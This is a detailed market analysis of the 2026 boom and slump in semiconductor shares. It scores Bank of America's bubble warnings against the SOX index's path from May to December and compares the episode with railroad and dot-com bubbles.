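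Money also moved into chip shares from other industries. Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* gave the example of bank shares, which did not benefit even though analysts had raised their forecasts for bank profits. Investors that spring evidently wanted rising profit forecasts that were connected with AI.

### Krinsky's forecast of a 25% to 30% fall

Jonathan Krinsky of BTIG made the most specific prediction. In early May he warned of a 25% to 30% correction in the SOX and said the rally was in some ways more extreme than the one that ended in 2000. He based his forecast on price patterns, so it did not depend on who was right about profits.

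A fall of that size would have erased only part of the rally. It would have taken the SOX from its mid-May level of about 11,800 to between 8,260 and 8,850. The index would still have been around or slightly above its February high, and at least 13% above its mid-May 200-day average. Investors who had held since March would have kept a gain of about 20% or more, while those who had bought in May would have lost more than a quarter of their money.

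### Four positions inside Bank of America

Others at the bank besides Hartnett and Arya also published their views. Savita Subramanian, its head of US equity strategy, advised clients to take profits, and the derivatives team had its own measure of bubble risk.

| Who | Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Savita Subramanian | Take profits; S&P 500 at 7,100 at the end of 2026 | The S&P 500 well above 7,100 on 31 December |
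| Michael Hartnett | Sell signal for shares on 22 May | Global shares higher two to three months later |
| Derivatives team | AI bubble growing, with large moves likely in both directions | A calm Nasdaq |
| Vivek Arya | Rally led by earnings | Profits in 2027 far below forecasts |

Subramanian's note of Friday 5 June was titled "Too many red flags. Take profits." Her team tracks ten conditions that tend to appear before the S&P 500 peaks, and seven were present, the average number at past peaks. One of the seven was the "Rule of 20", under which shares are expensive if the price-earnings ratio plus the inflation rate exceeds 20. With a ratio above 30 and inflation above 4%, the sum was more than 34.

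Another condition was an extreme gap between expensive and cheap shares. According to Axios' *Bank of America warns of "too many red flags" in stocks* (2026), the returns of the best and worst performing technology companies differed by 120 percentage points, the widest gap since February 2000, when it was 130.

Roytburg wrote that the note made Subramanian look like Nostradamus because the market fell so soon. But Axios reported that the note came out late that Friday, and the SOX had already fallen 10.3% that day, so clients who followed the advice on Monday sold their chip shares after most of that week's losses. The gauge had also been close to its warning level for months. Fortune (2025) reported that six of the ten conditions were already present in October 2025. The S&P 500 then rose by more than a tenth to a record on 1 June.

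Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley called the June fall "inevitable and ultimately healthy", and his team expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Subramanian kept her year-end target of 7,100 at the end of June, when it implied a fall of about 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Both targets were for the whole index rather than chip shares, and Wilson's team expected money to move out of chips and into the rest of the market.

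Hartnett's position could be tested sooner. His Bull & Bear Indicator reached 8.0, a sell signal, on 22 May, about when he had predicted. *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026) reports that global shares lost an average of 2% to 3% in the two to three months after the 17 sell signals since 2002. He also thought that investors were unlikely to sell before the large share offerings planned for that summer. Because the average loss was so small, a rise after one signal would prove little, and a mild fall would not show whether chip shares were in a bubble.

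The derivatives team's Bubble Risk Indicator runs from 0 to 1 and combines an asset's returns, volatility, momentum and fragility. In December 2025 it was still fairly low for the main AI shares, according to investingLive (2025). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that by late June 2026 it had reached 0.8 for the Nasdaq, and that Micron, AMD and Intel were among the highest-ranked companies. The team considers both large gains and large losses more likely above 0.8. It wrote that "the AI bubble continues to expand", as quoted by Økonomisk Ugebrev.

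The same team had earlier argued that AI shares were not in a bubble because volatility was low. Goyder reported that in the 2026 rally the team saw the Nasdaq-100 and its volatility rising together, which it considered rare except in recoveries from a crisis. By the team's own standard, the rally now showed the sign of a bubble that had been missing. Hartnett, by contrast, had listed collapsing volatility among his signs in May. Both could be right if he meant volatility in the broad market, where chip shares and other shares often moved in opposite directions and partly offset each other, but published accounts of his note do not specify which measure he used.

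The team suggested a hedge and did not tell clients to sell. Clients would buy put options on a Nasdaq-100 fund, which gain value when the fund falls, and sell similar options on an S&P 500 fund to reduce the cost. The trade would pay off if technology shares fell much further than the rest of the market by December. If the Nasdaq stayed high, clients would lose at most a small premium on the hedge while their shares kept their gains. Because the gauge does not indicate whether prices will rise or fall, neither a crash nor a further surge would prove it wrong.

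Another of the bank's models implied a 13% gain for the S&P 500 over the next year, based on how much of a portfolio Wall Street strategists recommend holding in shares. Miami Herald's *Bank of America issues blunt warning to Wall Street on stock market* reported this figure from a note of 1 May. The bank published so many views that at least one was almost certain to be right, so clients needed to know in advance which of its forecasters to follow.

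Arya's view was the hardest to test with share prices. On 13 May, in the same week as Hartnett's note, his team raised its price target for AMD from $450 to $500 and for the chip designer Marvell from $125 to $200, according to MT Newswires' *US Semiconductor Sector Set for AI-Driven Acceleration, BofA Says* (2026). A lasting fall below those levels would count against the targets. But "earnings-led" describes why prices had risen, and could remain true even if they later crashed. When chip shares did fall in July, Arya called it a "summer reset" and raised his forecasts for cloud spending. His case rests on 2027 profits, which chip companies will not finish reporting until early 2028.

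## Chip shares after the warning, June to December 2026

The SOX kept rising for more than five weeks after Hartnett's note. It closed at a record 14,634.72 on 22 June, about 24% above its mid-May level, but had fallen 43% by 20 November. On 4 December it closed at 9,362.48, roughly a fifth below its level when he compared it with France in 1720.

### The index from May to December

| Date in 2026 | SOX | Change since 14 May | Distance from 200-day average |
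|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | about 11,800 | | 62% |
| 29 May | about 12,820 | +9% | 65% |
| 22 June (record) | 14,635 | +24% | about 77% |
| Mid-July | about 12,290 | +4% | about 38% |
| 11 August | about 12,120 | +3% | about 30% |
| 15 September | about 11,250 | −5% | about 13% |
| 6 October | 13,218 | +12% | about 28% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | −6% | about 6% |
| 5 November | about 9,100 | −23% | about −15% |
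| 13 November | 10,146 | −14% | about −6% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | −29% | about −22% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | −21% | about −14% |

The mid-July level follows from MacroBusiness' *AI bubble pops* (2026), which put chip shares 16% below their June record. The August and September levels come from *费城半导体指数涨3%，报9916.56点* (2026), a market update in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, and are intraday levels, not closing levels.

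The distances from June onward are estimates. Hartnett's figure of 62% implies an average of about 7,280 on 14 May, and the later averages use prices estimated by drawing straight lines between known levels. This method gives 68% for 29 May, while ByteTree measured 65% at about that time, so the estimates could be off by several percentage points.

The reading was highest at the June record, just as the Nasdaq's was highest at its 2000 peak. It was probably between 75% and 79%, above the 73% in Hartnett's table for France but far below the SOX's own reading of about 120% in March 2000. An investor who took the 62% reading as the top and sold was more than five weeks early.

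The worst losses began on 6 October, from a much lower reading. The SOX was only about 28% above its average, because that average had risen by some 3,000 points since May. The gap at past bubble peaks averaged 35%. The index then lost 36% in just over six weeks.

The SOX lost 21% in July but recovered through late September, and its close of 13,218 on 6 October was within 10% of the June record. It then fell in each of the next eight sessions, losing 15.7% in total, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October.

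The index's swings were much larger in November. Ehsan puts the fall on 5 November at 12.25%, while EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) puts it at 11.48%. An intraday level in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，报9402.13点* (2026) implies that the index had closed near 10,320 the day before, so it ended 5 November at about 9,060 by Ehsan's figure or 9,140 by EconoTimes'. It was up 6.8% the next morning, then fell 10.73% on 20 November and 7.88% on 24 November. If annual volatility were 35%, a typical daily move would be about 2.2%, and a 12% fall would be more than five times that.

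The 24 November close may have been lower than the one on 20 November. It would have been higher only if the SOX had gained at least 8.6% on the Monday in between. A gain that large was possible that month, and the index was back at 9,187 by Friday 27 November. The total fall was therefore at least 43%.

A press report that Nvidia lost nearly 29% in a month remains unconfirmed, but the figure is plausible because the SOX index fell 26% between 19 October and 20 November. Nvidia also seems to have lagged other chip companies in the week to 4 December. The SMH fund, with 17% of its money in Nvidia, gained 0.2% that week, while the SOXX fund, with 6%, gained 2.6%.

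### From the sell signal to the June record

Hartnett's Bull & Bear Indicator reached 8.0, its threshold for selling, a week after the note. *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* reported the signal on Friday 22 May, while Wallstreetcn dates it to 26 May, the day US markets reopened after a holiday weekend. Ahead of that summer's big listings, the team also examined what followed the ten largest share offerings in history and found a mixed record. Chinese shares rose strongly in the months after Alibaba and the bank ICBC listed, but the wider market was much lower nine to twelve months after the Visa and AIA offerings.

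In the second half of June, with the SOX near its record, the indicator stood at 9.2. Hartnett advised selling into strength until the Federal Reserve's meeting on 29 July. He thought only a fall in oil prices large enough to bring inflation below 3% could keep the boom from turning into stagflation (weak growth with high inflation). He also expected investors to lose confidence if President Trump's approval rating had not clearly recovered by September, because Republicans might then lose the Senate in November.

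According to Wallstreetcn, about 60% of the gauge's 17 sell signals since 2002 had worked, and the worst falls afterwards were 15% to 20%. A fair coin would get at least ten of 17 right about 31% of the time. But shares usually rise over two or three months, so random sell signals would be right less than half the time. The gauge therefore probably had some value.

By early October the indicator was at 8.8 and the S&P 500 was close to its record, so after more than four months the sell signal had not worked for American shares as a whole. Chip shares were also higher than in mid-May, but still below their June record.

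### The railway comparison

As the year went on, Hartnett compared AI with nineteenth-century railroads in more detail. In June he calculated that AI companies made up 39% of the S&P 500. Wallstreetcn described this as comparable to the dominance of railroad shares in the 1880s. But Llewellyn-Smith's *Sell with both hands* quotes Hartnett calling 39% roughly the "ceiling of bubble concentration ex. railroads 1880s", which excludes railroads, whose share had gone much higher.

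In an early October note, Hartnett called AI the largest bubble since the railroads and described how two railroad booms had ended. 卜 summarizes the note for Chinese readers in *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月，只有科技和通信板块在涨*.

| | Railroads to 1873 | Railroads to 1881 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Tripled in 11 years | Up about 2.5 times in four years | SOX more than doubled in 12 weeks |
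| Share of the US market | not reported | 63% | 39% of the S&P 500 |
| Investment relative to GDP | About 5% at the peak | not reported | 3.5% to 4% expected in 2027 |
| Government bond yields | Falling | Falling | Rising |

In the first boom, the American railroad network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. The Franco-Prussian War then led European investors to take their money home, and American credit shrank. Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed railroads, failed in 1873, and about 115 railroads went bankrupt over the next 12 months.

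The second boom ended mainly because companies had built too much. Construction quadrupled in four years, and the new lines competed for the same freight. Lower freight rates cut revenue and profits, which led to a banking crisis and a recession that lasted from 1882 to 1885.

Hartnett acknowledged that AI might have some advantages over the railroads. Spending by the big cloud companies was still smaller relative to the economy than railroad spending had been, and chip prices were rising, whereas freight rates had fallen by about 5% a year. But he thought bond yields made the AI boom more fragile. He also saw early signs of what had ended both railroad booms: a credit event, a sudden loss of liquidity and an outflow of foreign capital. His evidence was the rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt, the exchange rate between the Australian dollar and the yen, and the sell-off in French government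 bonds.

The railroads are a better precedent for the financing of AI than for the rise in chip shares. Tripling in 11 years is a gain of only about 10% a year, and steady growth at that rate puts a price about 4% above its 200-day average. Even the second boom, if steady, would have put prices only about 9% above that average. Unless prices surged at some point within those years, their distance from the average would have given little warning of either collapse.

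The same note compared the market with the six months before the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, when technology shares rose more than 40% and every sector outside technology and telecoms fell. A year earlier, Hartnett had put that technology gain at 61%. The comparison is reasonable with either figure, because shares in 300 of the S&P 500's companies were below their 200-day averages in October 2026 while the index was near its record.

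### The signal ends and the selling gets worse

In mid-October the indicator dropped from 8.1 to 7.4, which ended the sell signal. Share prices had fallen across more of the world, hedge funds were betting against oil and the S&P 500, and less money was going into risky bonds. Hartnett warned that the end of a sell signal was not a signal to buy. He wanted the Federal Reserve to restore its credibility by raising interest rates on 28 October, and he wanted worries about AI borrowing to ease. Investors put the chance of that rate rise at 14%, down from more than half.

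The warning was useful because the SOX fell another 24% between 16 October and 20 November. An investor who followed the gauge mechanically would have bought back chip shares just before their steepest losses. Hartnett preferred small companies, property trusts and retailers, and did not add to technology shares.

Hartnett had already recommended long-term government bonds at the start of October, when the ten-year yield reached 5.33%, its highest since 2002. By 20 November the yield had fallen to about 5%, a drop that raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 2.5%. The SOX, an index of chip shares, fell 36% between 6 October and 20 November.

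Hartnett also thought that the price customers paid for chips would decide the direction of the economy and markets in 2027. If chip prices kept rising, it would show that the United States and China were still racing to build AI, and investors would return to technology shares in mid-November. If chip prices fell, lenders would become more cautious and growth in AI spending would peak. Investors would then have to rely more on income, such as bond interest, than on rising asset prices.

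The reasoning is plausible for memory makers, whose profits depend heavily on price, but less convincing for the whole market. Higher chip prices can mean that customers want more computing power, but they can also result from a shortage of factories, and they make each data center more expensive. A cloud company that pays twice as much for memory has to borrow more for the same number of servers.

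In late October, Hartnett named more conditions for buying. According to 李 in *美银Hartnett：“战术避险”至11月中旬，短期判断取决于“三大条件*, he advised caution until mid-November, by which time he hoped investors would have absorbed the risks from the American elections, the French bond market and AI borrowing. He outlined three possible outcomes for 2027: the AI bubble keeps growing, moderate growth lifts most shares, or tighter credit causes a recession with falling prices. He thought fund managers were underestimating the third outcome, because only 6% of those in his bank's October survey expected a hard landing for the economy.

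On 6 November, the day after the SOX's worst fall of the month, Hartnett and colleagues set stricter conditions. They would stay cautious until the Federal Reserve stopped raising rates, the ten-year yield fell below 4.5% and oil fell below $80 a barrel. Investors had put $92.3 billion into share funds over the previous four weeks, the most since June, so many had bought just before the fall.

Fund managers moved away from technology shares in November 2026. Bank of America surveyed 169 managers between 6 and 12 November, and 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) reported that the net share holding more technology than usual fell to 12%, from 37% in October. The October figure was the highest since August 2020, and the drop was the largest in a single month since June 2006. The net share is the percentage of managers who hold more than usual minus the percentage who hold less,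 so 45% holding more and 33% holding less would give 12%.

### Bond yields

The ten-year yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points between mid-May and early October. Higher yields lower share prices most for companies whose profits investors expect to grow quickly. In the formula P = d / (r − g), suppose a share pays a dividend (d) of $1, and investors require a return (r) of 9% and expect growth (g) of 6%. The share is then worth $33.33. If the required return rises to 9.8%, its price falls 21%, to $26.32.

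This effect cannot explain the timing of the fall. The SOX was 12% higher on 6 October than in mid-May, although yields had risen a lot by then, and it collapsed in November while yields were below their October high. In *Peak Rates, Trough Semis*, a report of 20 November, Bank of America's analysts argued that interest rates now affected demand for AI as well as the value of shares, and that the SOX could not reach a lasting low until rates peaked.

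### The cost of borrowing for AI

Interest rates matter to chip demand because cloud companies' spending has outgrown the cash they bring in. Bank of America estimated that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, would fall from a surplus of $226 billion in 2024 to deficits of $140 billion in 2026 and $361 billion in 2027. In mid-October Hartnett had quoted consensus forecasts of much smaller deficits, $63 billion in 2026 and $163 billion in 2027.

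The bank forecast in July that cloud companies would spend $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027. If they had to close the whole $361 billion deficit by cutting investment, they would spend about $790 billion in 2027, 7% less than in 2026 instead of 35% more. The big companies have cash reserves, so they would probably not have to cut that much. But on these figures, all the growth in chip demand expected from cloud companies in 2027 depends on reserves or on money from lenders and shareholders.

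Lenders had already begun to demand higher yields. An index of bonds from financially strong American technology companies fell 9% in price in the year to early October, as its yield rose from 4.5% to 6.2%. Long-term bonds yielded 6.9% at Google, 7.5% at Meta and 8.4% at Oracle, which had borrowed heavily to build data centers. Hartnett thought these yields would soon attract buyers because the US government was backing the industry.

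Weaker companies faced much higher costs. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had bonds that at one point yielded 11 percentage points more than US government debt. The price of insuring its debt implied about a 63% chance of default within five years. This insurance is called a credit default swap, and investors can estimate the implied chance of default as

chance of default = 1 − e^(−sT / (1 − R))

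where s is the yearly cost of the insurance as a share of the debt, T is the number of years and R is the share of their money that lenders would recover. If the insurance costs 12% a year and lenders would recover 40%, the result is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

A default at CoreWeave would hurt chip makers even if the largest cloud companies stayed healthy, because it would remove a customer and might put used processors on the market. In his late October note, Hartnett also expected trouble if investors demanded more than 2 percentage points of extra yield on the big cloud companies' bonds, compared with about 1.3 points at the time. Forced selling could then spread to private lenders.

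He also suggested that the bond market might calm down if cloud companies cut their AI spending or sold a large amount of new shares. Lenders would welcome a cut in spending, but chip makers would lose orders, so an end to the credit strain would not necessarily help the SOX.

### Doubts about spending

AI companies eventually have to pay for the data centers with revenue from their customers. On 4 December, CNBC cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The SOX fell 6.4% that day. It had closed above 10,000 the day before for the first time since 13 November.

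Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so two flat months do not prove that demand has stopped growing. The flat months still matter because lenders and investors had planned for rapid growth, and a large customer that misses its target by a fifth may need fewer chips or more outside money. Nvidia also unsettled investors by announcing that it would miss the 4 December deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, which it expected to file by 9 December.

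### The case that investors oversold

In October, other Bank of America analysts thought investors had become too worried. They considered the fall in memory-chip shares largely unrelated to the health of the business, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Analysts Tie Memory-Stock Slide to Excessive Concern* (2026). South Korea's market, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, had by then fallen 30% from its June high.

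Several chip companies reported or forecast rising revenue. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Marvell's revenue rose 52%. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, expected about $8.6 billion in revenue for the last quarter of the year, up from $8.2 billion in the quarter before.

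But strong results were also common just after the 2000 peak, when chip sales kept growing for months as share prices fell. Memory shares depend on how long buyers will pay several times what a chip costs to make, and a quarter of record sales doesn't show how long that will last. The October analysts may still be right about the business, but their view was too early as advice on chip shares in general, because the SOX fell another 16% by 4 December.

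Deutsche Bank turned positive on American technology shares at the start of November, arguing that the sell-off had made them more attractive. 金融界's *纳指单月蒸发逾2万亿美元之后，华尔街开始寻找买点* (2026) also reported that Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley expected a rebound, because he thought investors had overestimated the risks from AI financing and the elections. Goldman Sachs based its optimism on seven signals, mainly from the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100, US stock options, and hedge funds' positions and money flows. The SOX, then near 10,600, lost about a fifth by 20 November and was still 12% below that level on 4 December.

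Wilson's team had expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 8,000, while Bank of America's Savita Subramanian had predicted 7,100. The index closed at about 7,292 on 4 December, much closer to Subramanian's target.

### Scoring the warning

Judging the warning fairly requires rules that don't depend on the outcome. The table measures from the estimated SOX close on the date of the note, excludes dividends and interest, and uses the nearest available index level for each later date.

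| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| After one month | Higher, by an uncertain amount |
| After three months | About 3% higher |
| After six months | 14% lower |
| Gain missed by the June record | 24% |
| Largest fall below the 14 May level | 29% |
| Largest fall from the June record | 43% |

The SOX was almost certainly higher one month after the warning, because if it had been back at 11,800 on Friday 12 June, it would have had to gain 24% in little more than a week to reach the June record. The three-month gain was so small that measuring it on a different day in August could have shown a loss.

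The six-month result is weak evidence on its own. At an annual volatility of 35%, the SOX typically moves about 25% in either direction over six months, so a 14% loss is not unusual. The result also depends heavily on the end date, with a 12% gain by 6 October and a 29% loss by 20 November.

Hartnett's advice to take some profits in early June did better than a sale on the day of the note. An investor who sold at the end of May, with the SOX at about 12,820, missed a further 14% gain, but six months later the index was 28% below that level. Selling only a small part of a holding gave little protection against such a large fall. An investor with $100 in chip shares at the end of May who sold a quarter of them would have had about $79 at the end of November, compared with $72 without selling.

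By 20 November, when it closed at 8,409, the index had fallen from its mid-May level by the 25% to 30% that Krinsky had forecast. An investor who bet against chip shares in May would first have faced a 24% loss.

On daily closes, the SOX has fallen more than 40% from its June record, past the threshold that *Bubbles for Fama* uses to define a crash. But the study used monthly returns, and the index was 37% below its record on 27 November, the last Friday of the month, so the fall does not yet count as a crash by the study's method.

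| Peak | Distance from 200-day average at the peak | Fall needed to return to that average | Largest fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1720 | 73% | 42% | 97% |
| Dow, 1929 | 18% | 15% | 89% |
| Dow, 1987 | 21% | 18% | 36% |
| Nasdaq, 2000 | 55% | 35% | 78% |
| SOX, 2000 | about 120% | 55% | 84% |
| SOX, June 2026 | about 77% | 43% | 43% by 20 November |

The chip index (SOX) has so far fallen almost exactly to where its 200-day average stood at the June peak. In each of the earlier cases, prices eventually fell well below the equivalent level. The 2026 fall is already larger than the one in 1987, after which the Dow set a new high within two years. To match the Nasdaq's loss after 2000, the SOX would have to drop to about 3,200, which is 66% below its close on 4 December.
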